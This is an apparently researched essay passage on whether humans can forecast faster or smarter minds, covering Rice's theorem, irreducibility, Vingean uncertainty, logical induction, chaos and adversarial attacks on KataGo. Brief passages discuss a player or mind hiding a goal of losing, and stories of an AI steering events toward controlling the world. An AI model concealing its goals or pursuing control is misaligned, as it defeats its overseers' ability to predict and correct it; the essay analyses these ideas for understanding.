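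Even here, the child can't predict every move. All nine opening squares lead to a draw if both sides play perfectly, so knowing that the superintelligence plays perfectly doesn't tell her which one it will choose. This uncertainty doesn't come from a difference in intelligence, since two perfect players would also be unsure of each other's moves.

Most of the decisions people want to forecast arise in what Arbital calls rich domains, which are more likely to have rules that people don't know. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* gives human psychology as an example. In such a domain, an observer might not recognise a solution even if she saw it beforehand, much as someone from the 11th century could look at the blueprint of an air conditioner without realising that it would cool a room. But rich domains also include easy cases, such as when a chess player in check has only one legal move,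 which anyone who knows the rules can predict.

Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that a mind will surprise an observer in proportion to the gap in intelligence between them. This seems to fail in both directions. In noughts and crosses, an enormous gap can produce little surprise. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes the opposite case, an AI that is less competent than people overall but searches options that people find hard to think about. Its strategies might be unpredictable even though they were worse than a person's, so being hard to predict isn't good evidence of intelligence.

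### When slowness only delays the forecast

The proof also leaves out time. With no deadline, a person could in principle retrace the reasoning of a mind that is merely faster than she is. If "smart" includes speed, she can therefore make the same decisions without being as smart. If it doesn't, the fast mind isn't smarter than she is, and the proof doesn't apply to it. Either way, the proof doesn't rule out that she can work out what the mind will decide, though she may do so too late.

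In a comment under Arbital's entry, a reader makes a similar objection about Deep Blue. A person could predict the program's exact moves by carrying out all its calculations with pencil and paper. The reader concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. For example, if a program examines 100 million positions a second for three minutes, a person who needs one minute per position would take about 34,000 years to predict one move. But the reader argues that Vinge's Principle then holds for such a program only because of time limits.

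Calculating a mind's output by hand would work even if the mind reasoned in ways no human does, because the person calculating doesn't have to understand the steps. But she would need the mind's complete program and everything it has perceived.

How late the forecast comes depends on the speed ratio, *r*, and on the clock time, *t*, that the mind takes to decide. Retracing the decision takes a person *rt*. If she can start *h* before the mind does, and the mind waits for *w* between deciding and acting, she finishes in time when

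*h* + *w* ≥ (*r* − 1)*t*.

Suppose a mind thinks 1,000 times faster than a person and makes a decision in one minute. A person who starts retracing its thoughts at the same moment will finish about 16 hours and 39 minutes after it decides. If the mind acts immediately, her forecast comes too late. If it was deciding what to bid at an auction 24 hours later, she finishes more than seven hours before the auction, but this works only if the mind doesn't reconsider. If it thinks about the bid for the whole day, she needs 2.7 years to retrace its thoughts.

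### Programs that nobody can check

Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. According to the theorem, no method can correctly decide for every program whether it has a particular behaviour, such as eventually printing the word "yes". The only exceptions are behaviours that all programs share or that none has.

No test can correctly tell, for every program, whether it is a calculator. Suppose such a test existed. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that first runs *P* and then, if *P* finishes, acts as a calculator. The new program is a calculator exactly when *P* finishes, so testing it would show whether *P* finishes. Since *P* could be any program, the test would solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this.

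Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) applied this reasoning to AI, as Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. An AI might run an arbitrary program and start hurting people if the program stops. A test of this AI's safety would have to determine whether the program stops. No test can do that for every program, so no test can correctly judge the safety of every possible AI.

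Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the calculator argument hasn't prevented anyone from building reliable calculators. An engineer only needs to predict the calculator she is building, not every possible program, and she can design it so that its behaviour is easy to check. They still see a problem for AI, because a very intelligent system could presumably run any program, and they think its makers should have to show that its behaviour is predictable. That demand is reasonable for a dangerous machine, but it isn't evidence that nobody can meet it. An office computer can also run any program that fits in its memory, and people routinely predict what its spreadsheet will do.

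Rice's theorem is about what programs do when they have unlimited time, and it applies equally to fast and slow machines. People usually want to know what a fast mind will do in the next hour or by Friday, and the theorem doesn't rule out predictions with a deadline. To find out whether a program prints "yes" in its first billion steps, one can run it for a billion steps and look. The obstacle to such a forecast is how long it takes to work through the steps.

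### The price of a shortcut

The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when they have enough extra time. Let *f*(*n*) be a running time for an input of length *n*. For any reasonable *f*, there are yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) steps, but that no Turing machine can solve in a time that grows more slowly than *f*(*n*). For example, Turing machines can solve some problems in *n*² steps that none can solve in *n* steps.

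No program can correctly predict every program while running much faster than the programs it predicts. The usual proof starts by supposing that a very fast predictor could always work out whether another program will output "yes" within *f*(*n*) steps on an input of length *n*. Someone could then build a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the predictor to find out what that program would output when given its own text, and outputs the opposite. Given its own text, the contrary program outputs "yes" exactly when the predictor predicts that it won't, so the predictor is wrong about that program.

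This is a real limit on shortcuts, but it applies only to a predictor that must handle every program, including one built to defeat it. A particular program may have an easy shortcut. For example, a program that counts to a trillion and then prints "done" takes a trillion steps to run, but anyone who reads it can predict the result immediately.

The theorem also compares running times that grow further apart as problems get larger. For example, *n*² is 10 times as large as *n* when *n* is 10, and a million times as large when *n* is a million. But a speed ratio of 1,000 stays the same however large the problem is. On Turing machines, such a constant factor usually doesn't change which problems can be solved within a given kind of running time, because a designer can make up for it by giving the machine a larger alphabet, so that each step does what previously took several.

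Constant factors do matter in some other models of computing. Ben-Amram and Jones (1999) proved that for a simple programming language, multiplying the running time by 232 allows programs to solve more yes-or-no problems. So if a person and a mind 1,000 times as fast both worked like programs in this language, the mind could settle some questions by a deadline that the person would miss. The person could still settle them by taking 1,000 times as long, so even this version of the theorem implies only a delay.

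How much a faster mind gains before a deadline depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a mind 1,000 times as fast can handle problems about 32 times as large in the same clock time. If each item added to the problem doubles the work, it can handle only about ten more items.

### Must a good predictor be complicated?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked how complex a program must be to predict well. He considered endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can generate. A predictor sees the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next digit. It has learned the sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. The complexity of a sequence, *K*, is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements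 it.

Legg proved that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

*K*(*p*) ≥ *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *p*. He also proved that some predictors achieve this while being only slightly more complex than *n*. So a predictor that works on everything up to a certain complexity has to be about that complex itself, and there is no short, elegant program that predicts everything.

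The proof uses a contrary program again. For any predictor, someone can write a generator that runs the predictor, sees which digit it will guess next, and outputs the other one. The predictor then gets every digit wrong. The generator is only a little longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some fairly simple sequence. Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses doesn't help, because the generator can output whichever digit the predictor considers less likely. (A mind that treated its observers this way would be defying their forecasts, which is a different problem from being fast.)

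A simple observer can still sometimes predict a complex mind. Legg gives the example of a sequence that starts with a long random string and continues with zeros forever. The sequence can be as complex as you like, yet a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right every time once the zeros begin. Similarly, a man with a complicated life story may take the same train every morning.

In its original form, the theorem also has nothing to do with speed. Legg gave the predictor unlimited time, memory and data. Running an em 1,000 times as fast doesn't make its program any longer, so by this measure the woman's friend from the previous section is no more complex after the speed-up.

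Legg points out, however, that the same proof works for measures of complexity that count computing time, because outputting the opposite of a predicted digit takes almost no extra time. A predictor that can learn every sequence a machine could produce with a certain amount of computing per digit must therefore do about that much computing per digit itself. This version does apply to a slow observer. She can't expect to keep up with everything a faster machine might produce, but whether she can keep up with a particular machine depends on what it does.

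### Computational irreducibility

Legg's theorem and the time hierarchy theorem are about predictors that must handle a whole class of cases. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram made a claim about individual systems. He called a system computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its state after, say, a million steps than to work through every step. He suggested that such systems are common in nature, and that this is why scientists have so much trouble with complex ones.

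Wolfram's best-known examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells that are each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new colour for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

Rule 128 is reducible, meaning that we can predict its later states without working through every step. A cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so a black block loses one cell at each end per step. A lone block of 101 cells has 101 − 2*t* cells left after *t* steps and vanishes at step 51. Rule 110, by contrast, can imitate any computer if given the right starting row, so a general shortcut for rule 110 would be a general shortcut for every computer program.

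Wolfram's definition is hard to make exact. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) points out that a system might reach its final state by a second route almost identical to the first. The original wording would then make the system reducible, even though the second route offered no advantage. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed a stricter definition and proved that if a system meets it, the system's *n*th state cannot be computed faster than by simulation. The proof does not establish which systems meet the definition, and Wolfram's view that most complicated-looking automata are irreducible is a hypothesis based on computer experiments.

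If a mind's thinking is irreducible, a forecaster has to work through as many steps as the mind does. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) notes that she can still be early if she has a faster computer. With a computer of the same speed, her forecast arrives at the same time as the act, and with a slower one it arrives afterwards. *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability* (2026), a preprint on free will and computation, says that a process's behaviour may not be available much earlier than the process itself produces it. Irreducibility therefore limits how early a forecast can be, whether the mind is stupid or clever.

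### Can anyone cut deliberation short?

Nobody has proved that thinking is irreducible, but Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue for something close to it. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it deliberates, because the result depends on weighing the reasons. If a fairly simple procedure could predict with certainty whether an AI will do harm, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run the procedure on itself and know the result of its deliberation in advance. This contradicts the assumption, so they conclude that no such procedure can exist.

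They admit that the starting assumption rests on intuition. It is plausible for hard decisions, but some deliberation is easy to cut short. If a doctor considers whether to poison her next patient, she will conclude that she shouldn't, and she can be about as certain of this beforehand as afterwards.

The argument also covers only procedures simpler than the mind itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an outsider who knew enough about someone's brain could in principle predict whether that person will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but they expect the prediction to take much more computing than the choice. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a long, correct calculation, though an observer who is already slower than the mind would finish it very late.

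The argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts either, as they concede. One of them says that, without reflecting on it in detail, he can be fairly confident he won't have ice cream for dinner. To cast doubt on such forecasts, they cite the good regulator theorem of 1970, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system must have the same structure as the system. A controller for an advanced AI would then be as complex as the AI and would need predicting just as much.

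This reading seems too strong. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without containing a model of every air molecule, because it only has to track the temperature. Likewise, an observer who wants to know one thing about a mind may need to model only part of it. The paper says that this point needs more discussion.

### Predictable at a coarser scale

The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld gave a more general reply to Wolfram in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They asked whether an irreducible system might become predictable when described in less detail, since people rarely need to know the exact state of every part of a system.

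Their method groups the cells of an automaton into blocks of *N* and gives each block a single colour. A coarse description works if it has a rule of its own that never gets out of step with the original:

P(*N* steps of the original rule) = one step of the coarse rule on P(start),

where P is the operation that turns blocks into single cells. In other words, someone who runs the detailed system for *N* steps and then blurs the result gets the same picture as someone who blurs the starting row and runs the coarse rule once. They required this to be exactly true for every possible starting row.

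Rule 146, for example, produces a complicated pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three, and coloured a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which black areas shrink steadily. So a person who can't predict the individual cells can still predict exactly what will happen to a large black area. But she learns nothing else, because once the large black areas have disappeared, the blocks stay white forever while the individual cells keep changing.

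They found a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. For the other 16, including rule 30 and its mirror images, they couldn't tell whether none exists or whether their computers weren't powerful enough to find one. The search is very large because there are 2^(2^*N*) ways to assign black or white to each possible block of *N* cells, which is 65,536 for blocks of four and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) searched up to blocks of seven with a method that abandons colourings early when they can't work. They found 56 more cases in which one of the 256 rules is a coarse description of another, all with blocks of five or six.

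The count of 240 makes the result look like a stronger answer to Wolfram than it is. Some of the coarse rules are complicated, so having one doesn't always make a system easy to predict. Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proved irreducible, and the predictable description they found for it contains almost no information. It colors a block of five cells black if the block has the pattern white-black-white-black-white, and white otherwise. The starting row can contain that pattern, but rule 110 never produces it, so every block is white from the first step on.

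This is a correct forecast, over any length of time, of something that an irreducible system will never do, although Israeli and Goldenfeld call it trivial, and it is trivial as a description of what rule 110 does. Song and Grochow explain that every such reduction to an all-white rule identifies a pattern that never occurs. Such forecasts can be valuable if they rule out a pattern that people care about, such as two trains on the same stretch of track.

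Israeli and Goldenfeld also built a less trivial example. Each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but anyone who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits. The example is artificial, since the two halves don't affect each other, but minds may have parts that are nearly as separate. For example, a mathematician's colleagues can know that she will go to lunch at half past twelve, even though her work on a proof may be impossible to shortcut.

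Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), argues that almost every automaton has a coarse description at a large enough scale. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) goes further and attributes irreducibility to a failure to identify the right variables. It gives the example of air in a room. Nobody can follow all the molecules, but the gas law *pV* = *nRT* relates the air's pressure, volume and temperature.

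This is right about the pressure. Better variables make it easy to predict, but they don't make the positions of the molecules any easier to work out. The analogy with air is also optimistic for minds. The gas law works because there are so many molecules that no single one matters much, whereas a decision to sign a contract can depend on one thought. Coarse forecasts are likely to work better for the total orders of 1,000 fast minds than for whether one of them signs.

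### What remains of the proof

The argument from copying does work if it includes a deadline. Suppose two chess players each have three minutes per move, and one reliably gets better results. If the weaker player could predict the stronger one's move in any position, without help and within the three minutes, she could play those moves and do just as well. She doesn't do as well, so she can't predict them all.

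This version holds for speed as well as quality of thought. The chess player from the previous section, who does 50 hours of thinking in each three-minute move, will probably beat an opponent who has the same mind but thinks at human speed, so she can't name all his moves before her time runs out.

The remaining limit is that people can't predict every exact act of the other mind in time and without machine help, in domains rich enough for that mind to do better than they can. This limit doesn't determine how often they will be wrong. If a fast mind ran a railway, a human dispatcher couldn't expect to know every platform change in advance on the night of a storm, but she might still predict most of them.

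## Can results be predicted when the individual moves cannot?

Railway passengers on a stormy night care much more about getting home than about which platform changes the dispatcher makes. If a fast mind ran the railway, someone might be able to predict that they would get home but not which changes it would make. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their result. The term refers to Vinge, but the argument comes mainly from two of Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2008 blog posts, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*.

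### Knowing the destination but not the turns

Yudkowsky, a weak chess player, asked what he could mean by saying that Kasparov is better than a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. He can guess either man's next move only by looking for the best move he can find himself, so he would guess the same move for both. But if they play each other, he expects Kasparov to win. This prediction is testable, because a draw or a win for Mr G would count against it.

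His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He has no idea which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took a different route. An astronomer predicts where a planet will be next year by calculating forward from where it is now, which also gives its position on every day in between. The passenger can predict the arrival without knowing the starting point, but his prediction doesn't include the route. He does need to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

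Several readers thought this was less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. Gravity isn't intelligent, yet a pinball that takes an unpredictable path still ends up in the hole at the bottom. In the discussion of a 2012 reposting of *Belief in Intelligence*, someone made the same objection with coins. Nobody can predict a fair toss, but in 1,000 tosses the share of heads will be between 45% and 55% about 99.8% of the time. Another reader compared the driver to a thermostat set to 20 degrees. We can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are inside.

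A thermostat helps explain how a result can be predictable when the individual moves are not. It keeps the temperature steady by adjusting its actions to whatever happens, as the driver does when he finds a road closed. With coin tosses, by contrast, anyone who knows the probabilities for each toss can calculate the probability of any total, so the forecast of the total adds nothing to the forecasts of the tosses. One commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that the same is true of the pinball and its bounces, but not of Kasparov and his moves.

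### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital explains the difference with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Suppose a forecaster gives every legal move a probability in each position where Deep Blue is about to move. RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities, so her forecast of the next move is the same for both players. But if she plays against them herself, she expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

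She should beat RandomBlue easily. All its knowledge of chess comes from her, and while she always plays the best move she can see, RandomBlue plays that move only as often as she predicted Deep Blue would. If her forecasts give RandomBlue a 5% chance of a losing blunder on each turn, it has an 87% chance of making at least one in 40 moves.

The same probabilities can be right for both Deep Blue and RandomBlue. Imagine 100 positions, each with one strange-looking move, such as giving up the queen, to which the forecaster gives a probability of 1%. The strange move is a blunder in 99 of the positions and brilliant in one, but she can't tell which one. Deep Blue plays the strange move only where it is brilliant, which is once in 100 positions, so her forecast is perfectly calibrated. RandomBlue also plays about one strange move per 100 positions, but in a random position, so the move is a blunder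 99 times out of 100.

A surprising move should worry a human opponent if Deep Blue makes it, but encourage her if RandomBlue does. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, she learns that she is in a position where the sacrifice works. If RandomBlue does it, she has almost certainly won. Suppose she thought Deep Blue would have a 90% chance of winning after the obvious move and a 20% chance after the queen sacrifice. If Deep Blue compared the two and chose the sacrifice, and she trusts its judgement, she has to raise the 20% to more than 90%. RandomBlue made no comparison, so its choice gives her no reason to raise her estimate. The same is true of a move by Deep Blue that came from a programming fault instead of its search.

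The rules of chess determine which strange move is brilliant, and the forecaster knows the rules but hasn't worked out all their consequences. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It) repeats the argument with the modern program Stockfish 17, and describes a better player as one who knows more of these consequences. Someone who knew them all would give the queen sacrifice a probability of 100% in one position and 0% in the other 99, and a lottery that chose moves with those probabilities would play as well as Deep Blue.

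### How far apart the forecasts can be

Suppose a forecaster has a 40% chance of predicting each of a stronger player's 40 moves in a game, independently of the others. On average she will get 16 right, and her chance of getting all 40 right is 0.4⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁶. These assumptions aren't quite realistic, since some moves are forced and easy to guess. But even if she were certain of half the moves and had a 40% chance on each of the other 20, she would predict only about one game in 90 million correctly from start to finish.

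Predicting the result is much easier. Chess federations rate players on the Elo scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, her expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The formula gives 0.5 for equal players, 0.91 for a gap of 400 points and 0.99 for a gap of 800. An expected score of 0.99 isn't quite a 99% chance of winning, because it could also mean 98 wins and two draws in 100 games. Longer contests are even more predictable. In a match of nine games without draws, a player who wins each game with probability 0.91 wins the match more than 99.9% of the time.

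Elo ratings are calculated from results, so the forecaster doesn't need to know why one player is stronger. One player might be stronger because they do 50 hours of thinking in every three-minute move, and another because they have better ideas. In both cases, the forecaster can estimate the gap in strength from earlier games without following anyone's thoughts. So Vingean uncertainty applies to weak superhumanity as well as strong.

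However, the forecast depends on the gap in strength between the player and her opponent. For two equally strong players, the formula gives 0.5, even if both are far better than any human. When two fast minds compete for a contract, an observer may be unable to predict either their bids or the winner.

### Beliefs about computations that are too long to run

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for the forecaster's kind of ignorance, because it requires anyone certain of the rules of chess to be equally certain of everything that follows from them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated it.

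Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard for reasoners who haven't had time to work everything out. A reasoner gives probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a slow process proves more and more of the statements. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter version of the paper, summarises the standard as requiring that no trader who risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits with a strategy that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed to calculate each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the day's number. A reasoner who meets the standard is called a logical inductor,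 and they proved that a computer program can be one.

"Logical Induction" gives the example of a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists. The only way to be sure about a particular input is to run the program. If this takes one day for the first input, 10 days for the second and 100 for the third, the sixth takes 274 years. But after some point, a logical inductor will be nearly certain by day *n* that the *n*th output is 0, 1 or 2. If it weren't, a trader could forever keep buying shares in that prediction whenever the price was below 90 cents, and collect $1 for each when the program finished. The paper compares the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after verifying enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, could start to trust new ones before he had proofs.

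When a logical inductor can't find a pattern quickly enough, it uses frequencies. For example, it learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a given digit very far into π is a 7. It is also calibrated in the long run, meaning that if the claims it gives 80% are true at a stable rate, that rate is 80%. A reasoner could cheat at calibration by giving 80% to some claims it knows are true, to offset others that are usually false. The paper therefore also proves that no efficient method can find a predictable bias in the inductor's probabilities where the rate of truth is stable.

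The program in this example could be a fast mind that writes railway timetables, and the claim about its outputs could be that none of its timetables makes two trains collide. The theorem holds however long each case takes to check, so it doesn't matter whether the mind is a thousand or a million times faster than the observer. Someone too slow to run a computation can therefore still have well-founded beliefs about its result.

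The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. A logical inductor might be wrong about the first billion timetables and still meet the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that no computable formula can give a deadline by which an inductor will become confident of each provable statement. So the theorem is little help to someone who needs a forecast by a fixed date. It also applies to endless sequences of statements and guarantees nothing about a single decision.

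Reasonable predictions can look badly calibrated for a long time if the answers are correlated. The paper describes groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements. An unpredictable digit of π determines whether the statements in each group are all true or all false. A probability of 50% is reasonable for each statement, but a billion in a row may come true. A fast mind that makes a million decisions based on one mistaken assumption would cause the same problem.

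Logical induction also assumes that the observer can state precisely which computation she is predicting. An observer of a fast mind may not know its program or what information it has received, and she can't learn either by reasoning more. Even where logical induction applies, the paper's algorithm is far too slow to use, since it finds its probabilities by brute-force search. The paper calls its account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". This seems fair, since it proves that outcome forecasts of this kind are coherent but doesn't provide a practical way to make them.

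### Markets faster than their traders

People forecast results in stock markets without being able to follow the individual moves. Trading programs can react to a new price in less than a thousandth of a second. Among other things, they trade a futures contract in Chicago on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and a fund in New York that holds shares in the same companies. If either becomes cheap compared with the other, a program can buy the cheap one and sell the expensive one, which pushes the prices back together.

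Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, compared the prices of two investments that track the S&P 500, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. They found that the two prices move together almost perfectly over minutes, but that their movements within a single millisecond are nearly unrelated. Light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel between the two cities, so the movements could hardly be closely related at that scale. An observer can't tell which program will trade next, but she can be confident that the two prices will move almost together over the next minute.

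Faster trading has made this forecast of equal prices more accurate. According to Budish and his co-authors, profitable gaps between the two prices lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The firms don't need to want equal prices, because the trades they make to profit from a gap also close it. So a forecaster can sometimes predict the combined result of many agents' actions from an incentive they share, even when each agent is working against the others.

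How well results can be predicted depends on the length of time the forecast covers. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, found 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. Each lasted less than 1.5 seconds and moved a price by more than 0.8%. A person would have had little or no time to respond to most of them, but someone forecasting only the next day's closing price could usually ignore them.

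In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close, most of it within minutes, and then quickly recovered much of the loss. Some shares that normally cost tens of dollars sold for a cent. The US regulators' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, describes how many firms reduced their trading or withdrew when prices began moving strangely. People usually forecast prices by assuming that somebody will buy whatever is obviously too cheap, but for a few minutes too few firms were willing to. An automatic five-second trading pause in Chicago was enough to stop the fall in the futures price.

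### If nobody knows the goal

People can predict the results of Kasparov's games because they know he is trying to win. If he secretly wanted to lose, his skill would make their usual forecast less accurate, because he would be very good at hiding that he was losing on purpose.

Uncertainty about a player's goal limits how confident a forecast of the outcome can be. Suppose a player would score 0.99 if she wanted to win and 0.01 if she wanted to lose, and an observer is 90% sure that she wants to win. The observer should expect her to score 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.89. If she could always get the result she wanted, that would rise only to 0.90. Making a mind faster doesn't remove this limit.

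Arbital replies that an observer can often infer something about an agent's goal from the results of its actions. If its past actions were all different but had one consequence in common, the agent may want that consequence, and the observer can expect it again. A passenger who has never spoken to the driver, but has seen him take 50 people to the airport, can guess where the car is going. This works only if the goal stays the same and the earlier cases resemble the new one.

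Some forecasts don't require knowing a mind's final goal. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of finding a huge alien machine that contains metal pipes and superconducting cables. We might work out that the cables carry power efficiently, and therefore that something intelligent designed them, without knowing what the power is for. A forecaster may likewise expect a fast mind to keep its computers supplied with electricity without knowing what it is computing. This is a weaker kind of outcome forecast because it predicts only the means, and people may care most about the end.

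### If the world is chaotic

Some results may be beyond any mind's control. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that chaos limits even an arbitrarily intelligent system, because small errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, are useful for a few days, but after about 10 days they do worse than a guess based on the local climate.

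More precise measurements extend a weather forecast only a little. If errors double every day, measuring everything 1,000 times more accurately makes the forecast useful for only about 10 more days, and measuring a million times more accurately adds about 20. With the same thermometer readings, a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster would finish its forecast sooner, but the forecast would go wrong on the same day.

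AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates the limit by comparing chess with pinball. A better mind has a lot of room to improve on human play in chess, but nobody, however clever, can plan for what happens after a pinball has bounced more than a few times. AI Impacts uses this to dismiss stories in which an AI says one carefully chosen sentence to somebody and sets off a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control of the world. At some point the chain would pass through something chaotic, and the AI couldn't know what would happen next.

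This is a good objection to that kind of plan, but a capable mind doesn't need to rely on one. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter points out that people deal with weather mainly by preparing for whatever comes, and that a good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it. Another commenter argues that chaos makes systems easier to steer, because a tiny push can have large effects later. Someone who knew the state of the system well enough could choose which push to make.

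Others reply that steering works only with continued intervention. If the mind loses contact with the system, new errors grow and the system stops doing what the mind wanted. AI Impacts similarly says that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their methods daily. Other agents can also resist, and if they respond quickly, they may cancel the effect of a small intervention without being especially intelligent.

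The objection and the replies are compatible. A forecaster shouldn't expect a fast mind to cause a particular storm next month with one action today, but she might expect it to keep a greenhouse warm all winter. Speed helps with the greenhouse because a fast mind can calculate corrections more often. If errors double daily, a controller that corrects them every day lets them grow twofold between corrections, while one that corrects them every 10 days lets them grow about 1,000-fold. But frequent corrections also require sensors and heaters that respond quickly enough.

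Chaos may also occur inside the mind. According to AI Impacts, small differences in neural activity usually grow large in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original in detail. At 1,000 times human speed, the differences would grow large in less than a millisecond. Because an em is a digital program, running a saved copy could predict it exactly, but only if both receive exactly the same inputs. A word that arrives slightly later could be enough to make their thoughts diverge. Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of a chaotic system are often still predictable. If a man would reject a job in advertising in almost any mood, his copy will reject it too, even if they think of different reasons.

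### If the strong player has a hidden weakness

Even when the goal is known and nothing is chaotic, a strong player can lose to an opponent who has found a weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that used 4,096 search steps (visits) per move. It gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late.

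By the Elo formula, a score of 0.973 would make the adversary more than 600 points stronger than KataGo. But human amateurs can beat the adversary, and KataGo can beat the amateurs. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they give each player a single number for strength. An observer who had rated KataGo from thousands of ordinary games would have been almost certain that it would beat an opponent that loses to amateurs, but KataGo lost nearly every game.

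KataGo's developer then trained the program on positions from the attack. This worked well against the original adversary. It won 118 of 2,000 games against an updated network that used one visit per move, and none of 400 games when the network used 600 visits. But the researchers trained their adversary further, and it learned to beat the updated networks too. They show one game that it won when KataGo used 100,000 visits per move.

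*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that another version of the attack, with a larger and more elongated ring, still worked after KataGo had more defensive training. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 KataGo, which used 65,536 visits per move. The original attack had won 97%, so the defences probably made KataGo harder to exploit. Adversaries also won less often when KataGo searched more, but the new attack still won more than half of its games even though KataGo was searching 16 times as much per move as in the original test.

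Ordinary outcome forecasts are still useful despite these failures. KataGo still beats nearly everybody who hasn't studied this attack, so a forecaster needs to consider how its opponents are chosen. If one opponent in 1,000 knows the attack, KataGo's average score hardly changes. But a large prize for beating it may attract mostly opponents who know the attack, and its past record would then be a poor guide to its results.

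The attackers could also practise against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn between games, an advantage that rivals of a fast mind might lack. A mind that learned from each defeat would be harder to exploit, and a fast one could spend years of subjective time looking for its own weaknesses before the next game. But it would have to recognise them, and KataGo kept losing to new versions of the attack even after its developer had trained it on the old ones.

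## Does bounded rationality make a fast mind easier to predict?

The program that beat KataGo won by exploiting a mistake that KataGo made repeatedly. Someone who knew about the mistake could predict how KataGo would lose, even if she couldn't match its ordinary play. Bounded rationality means choosing as well as limited time, memory and information allow, which every real mind has to do, however fast it is. A mind's limits help a forecaster if they cause regular mistakes that she can learn to expect, and if those mistakes persist when the mind has 1,000 times as long to think.

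### The ant on the beach

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced the idea of bounded rationality in 1955. Economists usually assumed that people choose the best option available, but Simon thought they often settle for one that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, considers Simon's view more realistic, both as a description of how people behave and as an account of what they could compute.

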